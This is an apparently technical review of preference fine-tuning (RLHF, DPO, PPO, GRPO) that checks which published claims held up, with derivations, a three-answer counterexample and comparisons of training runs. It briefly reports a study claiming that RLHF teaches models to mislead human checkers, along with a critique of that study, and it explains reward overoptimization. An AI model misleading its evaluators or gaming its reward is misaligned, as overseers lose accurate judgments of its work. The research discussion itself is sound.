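# Which empirical claims about preference fine-tuning held up and which were later reversed

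## Preference fine-tuning, the claims made for it, and what counts as holding up

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Developers do this late in making a chatbot, after training the model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of what the model knows comes from that earlier stage. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT in January 2022 and ChatGPT later that year.

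Comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. Between 2022 and 2025, a handful of papers made claims about how well the method works, which shortcuts are safe and what it costs. Other researchers repeated those claims widely, but only some have since survived independent tests.

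### The procedure on one prompt

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that InstructGPT was developed from, had learned only to continue text, so it might respond to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old" with more phrases of the same sort, as Fortune (2022) reported. OpenAI's Jan Leike said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that it might instead digress on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw." *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and most later work starts from that method.

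It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts like the moon one, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. A frozen copy of the resulting model becomes the reference model, which is used to measure how far the model moves in later training.

Next, the SFT model produces several answers to the prompt, and a labeler compares them. Suppose one answer says that people flew to the moon in a rocket, walked around and brought home some rocks, while another describes how the lunar module separated from the command module before its powered descent. The second answer is accurate but no use to a six-year-old, so the labeler marks the first as better. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at once (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs). Their labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the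 time, presumably because of both carelessness and real differences in taste.

The comparisons then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. In practice it is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that produces a single score. What connects the scores to the labelers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

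$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad r_1 = r(x,y_1),\quad r_2 = r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rocket answer scores one point more than the lunar-module answer, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. A three-point lead gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

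The probabilities in this formula depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of them, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose to set zero at the average score of the answers their contractors had written. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality, a strong assumption for people who agree 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups, reward models correctly predicted the choices of labelers in the groups they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of labelers in the held-out group about 70% of the time.

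In the last step the language model trains against the reward model. It writes a fresh answer to the moon prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

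or in words, expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, over those prompts and over the answers that the model itself produces. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$: it is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. Beta ($\beta$) sets the price of moving away. If training raises the probability of some answer from one in a thousand to one in ten, the logarithm for that answer is about 4.6, and with beta at 0.1 the answer's net score is its reward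 minus 0.46.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments. It was trained on a limited set of comparisons (33,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and its scores are least reliable on text unlike anything in that set. Suppose the winning answers mentioned rockets more often than the losing ones. A model trained hard enough to maximize the score may then mention rockets in every answer, and its reward keeps rising while its answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

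### Other ways to use the comparisons

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for the last step. It samples fresh answers, scores them, and limits how far any single update can change the model. DPO (direct preference optimization) rearranges the same objective algebraically to train directly on stored comparisons, without a separate reward model or fresh answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, with no further training of the language model. An AI judge is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or to grade one.

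Researchers use AI judges for two purposes. A judge can replace people in supplying the training comparisons, which turns RLHF into RLAIF. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. A judge can also grade finished models, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) checked such judgments against human votes. Much of the evidence on training methods consists of win rates, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. An AI judge often picks the winner, so its biases can distort the results. If judges favor long answers, any method that merely makes a model wordier will look like an improvement.

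DPO soon had variants. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, describes two early ones: IPO (Azar et al., 2023), which does not assume that a reward model underlies people's preferences, and KTO (Ethayarajh et al., 2024), which needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label on each answer instead of pairs. New variants kept appearing throughout 2024, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), whose author helped build several of the early DPO models.

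Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, so it needed a special experimental design. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a large reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. They then trained other reward models on its choices, optimized against those models' scores (the proxy rewards), and measured how the gold reward changed.

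### The claims

These are the claims at issue, in the short form in which people usually repeat them:

- DPO matches PPO or beats it (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023).
- Later DPO variants improve on DPO (Azar and colleagues, 2023; Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2024; many others).
- Overoptimization follows fixed, predictable curves (Gao and colleagues, 2022).
- AI feedback is as good as human feedback (Lee and colleagues, first version 2023).
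- AI judges favor longer answers (Zheng and colleagues, 2023).
- Preference tuning makes a model's answers less diverse (Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*) and its probabilities less well calibrated, meaning that they match less closely how often it is right (*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of earlier findings).
- Ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people (Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*).

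The papers themselves were mostly narrower than this. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on controlling sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tested summarization and two kinds of dialogue, and used a simpler relative of PPO for reinforcement learning. The curves of Gao and colleagues come from a simulation with no human judges, and they warn that their finding on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with a single trick, padding out the numbered lists in 23 answers, and GPT-4 resisted it far better than the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. The results in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* come from people who had a few minutes, three to ten for example, to check answers about long texts or pieces of code.

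Because of these limits, which are not defects, a later study can contradict the one-line version of a paper's findings without contradicting the paper itself. It therefore helps to check each time which of the two was wrong.

### Four verdicts

A claim has *held up* if independent teams found an effect in the same direction and of similar size. Size matters because if a bias turns out to be a tenth as large as first reported, the original number is a poor basis for planning, even though the direction was right.

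A claim is *qualified* if it is true only under conditions that the original paper did not state. For example, if DPO matched PPO on chat but lost to it on programming, the 2023 claim would be qualified, because the 2023 paper reported no programming tests and named no such exception. If a paper did state the condition and later writers left it out, the later writers are at fault.

A claim is *reversed* when later evidence points the other way. A rerun that fails to find the effect is weaker evidence. It counts toward a reversal if it could have detected an effect of the original size, and otherwise it shows very little.

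A claim is *unsettled* when good studies disagree about it and nobody knows why. It is qualified instead when the disagreement can be traced to a condition, such as whether a study used fresh answers or a fixed dataset.

Two of the seven claims are that two methods perform equally well. Such claims need extra suspicion because a small study can find no difference even when it had little chance of detecting one. When Lee and colleagues write that people liked the RLAIF and RLHF models equally, they mean that the win rate did not differ significantly from 50%. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points either way, so a method that truly wins 55% of the time will usually pass for a tie. With 2,500 comparisons, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

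The training itself is a messier source of noise. Lambert warns that published results in this field are "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings", and advises reading several papers on a topic before taking any single result as definitive. One experiment is therefore seldom enough to show that a claim has held up or been reversed.

### Wrong from the start, or true and then outdated

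A failed claim may have been wrong when it was published, perhaps because the code had a bug or the comparison was unfair. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code behind the paper by Wen and colleagues and attribute much of the paper's evidence to major bugs. If they are right, the evidence was already weak in 2024.

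Other claims were correct when they were made but stopped being true as newer models replaced the ones they described. The most likely example is length bias in AI judges, which in 2023 were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 newer judges and found almost no length bias in any of them. That result doesn't contradict what Zheng and colleagues measured, but it would limit their finding to the judges of 2023.

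The clearest way to tell whether a claim was wrong or has become outdated is to run the same test on old and new models. If the old models still show the effect and the new ones don't, the models changed. If a corrected test finds no effect even in the old models, the original claim was wrong. Researchers can seldom make this comparison with commercial models because companies withdraw them. They usually have only a new test on new models, so a different result could come from either the test or the models. *Reliability without Validity* measured length bias differently from the 2023 test, which used padded lists, and it cautions against generalizing beyond its setting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used another measure and found that some families of judges still favor longer answers, while one leans toward shorter ones. The claim about length bias is plausibly outdated, but the evidence is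 not yet strong enough to be sure.

How fast a claim can go out of date depends on what it is about. A proof that two training objectives have the same solution remains valid when new models appear. Claims about "AI judges" or "RLHF models" can date quickly because the models in use change every few months. The comparison of DPO with PPO falls somewhere in between, since the algorithms have kept their names but the training pipelines around them have grown. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from late 2024, used about a million preference pairs by Lambert's account, and it followed preference training with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, such as mathematics. By 2026 many leading recipes also train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. A tie between two algorithms on 6-billion-parameter models in 2023 may have been real and still be a poor guide to which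 of them a developer should use in such a pipeline.

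## Mathematical proofs on whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent

The claim that DPO matches PPO rests partly on Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of DPO from the objective that PPO maximizes, which is expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence. The derivation applies to the exact solutions of two optimization problems, and no training run reaches either solution exactly.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

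Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose that the model may give the possible answers any probabilities at all. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and flipping its sign turns the maximization into a minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$. These products don't sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

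$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the solution is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose the reference model gives the rocket answer half the probability of the lunar-module answer, and the rocket answer's reward is one point higher. At a beta of 0.5, the solution makes the rocket answer about 3.7 times as probable as the lunar-module answer.

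The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. DPO gets rid of it by running the formula backwards, from the model to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which therefore cancels. The probability that a labeler prefers one answer to another now depends only on numbers that the two models can supply. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and making the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

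$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, except that $s_\theta$, which is computed from the two language models, replaces the reward model's score.

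Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model, and apart from such constants, every reward function corresponds to some model. The proof assumes that beta is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The derivation also assumes that Bradley–Terry describes the labelers' preferences and that the model can represent any distribution over answers. DPO and RLHF arrive at the same model only if the comparisons also determine how all the relevant answers rank, including answers that nobody compared.

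### A counterexample with three answers

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) challenge that last requirement in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They prove that any solution PPO can find from a set of comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, but that DPO has further solutions which PPO cannot reach. The proof of the second claim uses a toy case with three answers and a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$.

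| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The trained model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities $a$ and $b$. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$. A model that gives $y_3$ nine times out of ten can therefore have zero loss, although nobody rated $y_3$. PPO cannot produce this model, because its exact solution multiplies each reference probability by the finite factor $e^{r/\beta}$, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

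A real language model never assigns an answer exactly zero probability, though, because its last step, the softmax function, gives every token some positive probability. The zero also violates the assumption in Rafailov and colleagues' theorem, so the example doesn't contradict it.

Suppose instead that the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001. The example's claim about DPO still holds, since $y_3$ still appears nowhere in the loss, but its claim about PPO does not. At a beta of 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper, PPO's exact solution also makes $y_3$ nine times as probable as $y_1$ if the reward model scores it 0.84 points higher. The reward model can do so because the single comparison in the data does not constrain the score of $y_3$. Even at a reference probability of one in a million, a lead of about 1.5 points would be enough. The two sets of solutions are therefore the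 same unless the reference probability of $y_3$ is exactly zero.

The algorithms still differ in how they behave during training. PPO samples from the model, so if $y_3$ becomes common, PPO will sample it, score it and apply the KL penalty. DPO trains only on the stored answers, so where the displaced probability goes depends on how the network generalizes. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight answers and a small neural network. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some missing answers too, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low. The hazard can therefore arise without an exact zero, but a demonstration this small doesn't show how large it is in a language model.

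### Does the equivalence depend on the reference model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence holds only if the exact RLHF solution gives the preferred answer more probability than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. They define $\delta$ as $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when a model favors the preferred answer. For the RLHF solution,

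$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

so a reference model that leans strongly the wrong way can outweigh the reward. Say it makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as probable, which puts $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at −6.9. A reward lead of 0.2 at a beta of 0.1 adds 2, and the RLHF solution still makes the rejected answer about 135 times as probable.

The DPO loss depends on $\delta$ only through the difference $\delta - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In this example, training that moves $\delta$ from −6.9 to −4.9 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.60, even though the model still heavily favors the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues add that models can get stuck in this region because the gradient shrinks as $\delta$ rises. How much it shrinks depends strongly on $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Here the weight on the pair falls to about two-thirds of its starting value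 by the time the two answers are equally probable. If $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ were −47, it would fall to about 2%.

Such values are common. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and a beta of 0.1, Yang and colleagues found their assumption violated for 45.5% of pairs. The reward added only 0.20 to $\delta$ on average, while $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs in which the reference model already gave the rejected answer a higher probability. Length probably explains much of this, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer usually has a lower total than a short one, however good it is.

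The theorem itself has a more serious problem. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution into Bradley–Terry is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. To show that the objectives nevertheless differ, they take a pair that violates the assumption, raise $\delta$ slightly above the RLHF solution, and find that the DPO loss falls. But they treat the label as certain, and with a certain label the loss falls whenever $\delta$ rises, for pairs that satisfy the assumption as well. Bradley–Terry labels are not certain. If labelers choose $y_w$ with probability $p = \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ and $y_l$ otherwise, the expected loss is

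$$-p \log \sigma(z) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-z), \qquad z = \beta(\delta - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(z) = p$, so $z$ equals the reward difference and $\delta$ equals $\delta_{\pi^*}$, whether that is positive or negative. The equivalence holds even with a bad reference model, but treating one label per pair as certain breaks it, even with a good one.

The paper is right on a narrower point. Neither method guarantees that the finished model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, and a falling DPO loss is not evidence that it does. Yang and colleagues also propose a modified loss with an extra margin. When they trained the reference model on rejected answers to make it worse, DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 15–17% on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, compared with 24–28% for the new loss. This is a good reason to worry about poor reference models,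 but it doesn't test the theorem because the experiment compares DPO with the new loss, not with RLHF.

### Why a separate reward model can still help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and direct training on preference comparisons have the same solution if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions and both fits are exact. This holds regardless of the amount of data or its coverage. A reward model also can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, so training one seems unnecessary under these conditions.

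Yet in experiments by Swamy and colleagues, training with a separate reward model worked better than training directly on the comparisons. They trained Pythia models (a family of small open models) to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o as the judge. To rule out differences between algorithms, they used the DPO loss for both methods. The offline version trained on the stored comparisons. The online version sampled 25 answers per prompt from the current model, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same comparisons, and used the best and worst as a new pair. The online version's win rate was 10–12 points higher, and the lead stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data.

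Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to express complicated ones. A reward model can therefore learn a fairly simple rule for scoring summaries, and reinforcement learning then finds a model that scores well by that rule. DPO has to learn the model that writes summaries, which is more complicated, directly from the comparisons. In theory, the scoring rule and the model determine each other, but deriving the model from the rule requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

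Several results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the language model did about as well at best-of-n selection as reward models of equal size. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that fresh samples help simply by adding training data. Swamy and colleagues also tested two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. The online advantage shrank to about one point at most with two-word summaries, and it vanished when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A scorer can learn ROUGE-L only by, in effect, memorizing those summaries.

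These two tasks differ from ordinary summarization in other ways, and all the evidence comes from small models on one kind of problem. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals. Still, their controlled comparison makes it hard to argue that a reward model is useless in practice just because DPO and RLHF are equivalent in theory.

### GRPO and DPO

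*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, is closely related to DPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. The resemblance to DPO is clearest in a group of two. If one answer is right and the other wrong, their scores are +1 and −1, and training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely, much as DPO does with a preferred and a rejected answer. If both are right or both are wrong, their scores are zero and the pair has no effect on training.

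Developers usually use larger groups, on the theory that they give a better estimate of the average. In Wu and colleagues' tests, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time. (The first version of the abstract called the two "on par"; the revision has the figure.)

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a more exact link between GRPO and DPO. With right-or-wrong rewards and without PPO's limit on the size of updates, the GRPO gradient is a sum over pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each pair contributes the same term as in DPO, multiplied by a different positive weight. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) nevertheless proves that the algorithms are not equivalent, because the weight GRPO puts on a pair depends on the other answers in the group. By the formula in *Agentic Multi-Turn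 Reasoning*, a pair from a group with one right answer and 15 wrong ones counts about twice as much as the same pair from a group split eight and eight.

Both results are correct. Different pairs can push the same parameters in opposite directions, so changing the pairs' weights can change where training ends up, even if every weight is positive. Where the pairs come from matters at least as much. GRPO makes its own pairs from newly generated answers, so it most resembles the online version of DPO that Swamy and colleagues ran. The link between GRPO and DPO therefore doesn't support the idea that DPO on a fixed dataset would do as well as GRPO.

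### From exact solutions to training runs

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation has held up. Xu and colleagues build on it, Yang and colleagues accept its algebra, and Swamy and colleagues prove a version of it in a different way. In practice, it is mostly useful for diagnosing why DPO and PPO produce different models from the same comparisons. The cause should be something the derivation assumes away, such as thin coverage, limited data, whether training uses fresh or stored answers, or imperfect optimization.

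The equivalence proof cannot be used to predict which method will do better. With one label per pair, the usual situation, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. The result of training then depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, neither of which appears in the derivation. Beta no longer fixes the distance from the reference model as it does in the exact solution.

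The training results are also unsettled, and the theorem is compatible with either method doing better. In Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment test, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO carefully and found that it beat DPO on every task they tried.

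## Head-to-head training runs of DPO and PPO

When a team trains one copy of a model with DPO and another with PPO on the same comparisons, the runs differ in more than their loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes. PPO uses fresh answers generated during training, while DPO uses stored ones, and the team may have tuned one run more carefully than the other. If the two models turn out equally good, "DPO matches PPO" could therefore be a claim about the loss, the freshness of the data or the tuning of the baseline. The 2023 experiments cannot separate these effects. Later experiments partly separate them, and freshness seems to matter more than the loss.

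### The 2023 experiments

For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues started both methods from the same fine-tuned copy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and chose DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both models were sampled at temperature zero, which means always picking the most probable next token. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of plain GPT-J, while DPO was much steadier. DPO had a wider lead on news articles, which neither model had been trained on, winning 36% of comparisons to PPO's 26%.

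Volunteers also compared the two models' summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The margin of error for 272 responses would normally be about 6 points, but it is somewhat larger here because several people judged the same pairs. DPO's lead is probably real, but it could be very small.

GPT-4 judged the same contest under two prompts. When the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, DPO won 47% of the time. When it added that a good summary is precise and concise, DPO won 54%. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because GPT-4 otherwise favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Their choice is defensible because 54% is closer to the volunteers' 58%, although on individual pairs GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often under the simple prompt (70% against 67%). But adding one sentence to the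 prompt changed the winner and moved DPO's win rate by seven points, more than its four-point lead in the main test.

The dialogue experiment had a bigger problem, which was that it included no working PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, starting from Pythia-2.8B. For PPO they downloaded a model that others had trained on the same dataset, but they couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. So they used best-of-128 as a "rough proxy for PPO-level performance". DPO matched it approximately or did better, which is a good result for a method that needs only one answer per question. But the case for the proxy rests partly on best-of-128 and PPO having the same objective, which doesn't guarantee equal results.

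Summarization is therefore the only 2023 test of DPO against a working PPO model on human preferences, since the sentiment test used a classifier's score as the ground truth. Rafailov and colleagues disclosed their use of the downloaded model and the two prompts. They also noted that they had barely tuned DPO, so the summarization result may understate what it can do.

### What careful tuning did for PPO

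Xu and colleagues showed how badly PPO can do with the wrong settings. Their clearest example comes from APPS, a collection of programming problems, where a program earned a reward of 10 during PPO if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. After SFT, the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's coding model, solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with a batch of 64 answers per update cut that to 18.0%.

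Three changes restored PPO's performance. PPO weights each answer by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer did than expected. Rescaling the advantages to a standard range brought the score back to 38.1%. A larger batch, which makes each update less noisy, raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training raised it to 44.4%. This last change also alters the training objective, because the KL penalty now measures distance from a moving reference model. The model in training can therefore move further from its starting point than the original objective would allow.

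Even the repaired PPO did not always help. These are the shares of introductory APPS problems that each model solved within five attempts:

| Code Llama size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

At 7 billion parameters, PPO was slightly behind SFT on the harder problems too. For coding, PPO therefore beat DPO at every size but was worth running only on the larger models.

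The most lopsided result comes from CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. For each problem, the 34B model wrote 1,000 programs, checked them against the public tests and submitted ten. It solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. Training had broken the DPO model, which Xu and colleagues found was writing meaningless snippets. The result is good evidence that DPO can collapse, but it is a poor measure of how much better PPO is, for the same reason as the comparison with the downloaded PPO model of 2023.

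The two methods also used different training data. PPO trained on programs it generated, while DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. Iterative DPO, which alternates between sampling new answers and training on them, did only a little better, at 3.2%. But it also trained partly on programs it hadn't generated. On APPS, whenever the model failed to write a correct program, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the preferred answer, and this happened for many problems. Neither coding test involved human preferences or a learned reward model, so they are weak evidence about RLHF in the usual sense.

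Xu and colleagues' dialogue test is closer to the original claim because it used the same Anthropic comparisons as the 2023 paper. They trained Llama 2 7B on this data and asked GPT-4 to judge the results. PPO won 42% of the matchups, DPO won 30% and 28% were ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58%, coincidentally the same rate at which people had preferred DPO's summaries in 2023.

Tuning doesn't explain this result, because PPO scored well above DPO even without the three changes. On a separate reward model that Xu and colleagues used only for evaluation, DPO scored 0.611, PPO without the changes 0.706, and the tuned PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but trains on fresh answers labeled by a learned reward model, scored 0.678, closing more than half of the gap. So on dialogue, most of DPO's shortfall came from its data.

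### The size of the gap on general benchmarks

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader and more even comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model built on Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, with a reward model for PPO trained on the same comparisons. They averaged results over six categories of benchmarks.

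PPO scored higher overall than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and its average lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. PPO was better at coding on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average, and worse at truthfulness on four of the five. It also averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, but only because of one dataset, a collection of votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were about 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

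The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on 14 datasets, and average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference tuning. The two sets of Chatbot Arena votes produced the lowest scores, but even without them the range was almost five points, or seven times PPO's average lead. DPO on the best dataset (61.0) beat PPO on the second-best (58.7) by 2.3 points. A developer with limited time should look for better preference data before switching algorithms.

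Unlike DPO, PPO can use a reward model larger than the model being trained, and that reward model can score answers to prompts that nobody has labeled. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's best average from 62.2 to 62.8. With that reward model and training prompts from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. Both additions required more computing time, and the larger reward model made little difference outside math.

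A repeat with Llama 3 8B gave a similar gap, 64.9 for PPO against 64.1 for DPO. (The paper states in one sentence that DPO won, but its table shows PPO ahead.) "Roughly matches" would have been a fair description of the results on chat and general benchmarks, where the gap is less than a point, but it is much less fair for coding.

### Fresh answers and stored ones

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), like Swamy and colleagues, kept the loss the same and changed only where the answers came from. They used IPO on four tasks (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat) in Gao and colleagues' simulated setting. The offline runs used a fixed dataset with labels from the gold model. The online runs sampled new answers and labeled them with a smaller model trained on the same dataset.

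Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Tuning and label quality probably don't explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, and the offline labels came directly from the judge used for the final scoring.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training did better because its answers were more varied or more useful. They saved everything an online run had generated and used it as a fixed dataset. In its original order, the data necessarily reproduced the online run, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm. In random order, the same answers were little better than the ordinary offline dataset, except on the chat task, where they nearly matched the online run. So the answers helped mainly because the model saw them around the time it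 might have written them itself.

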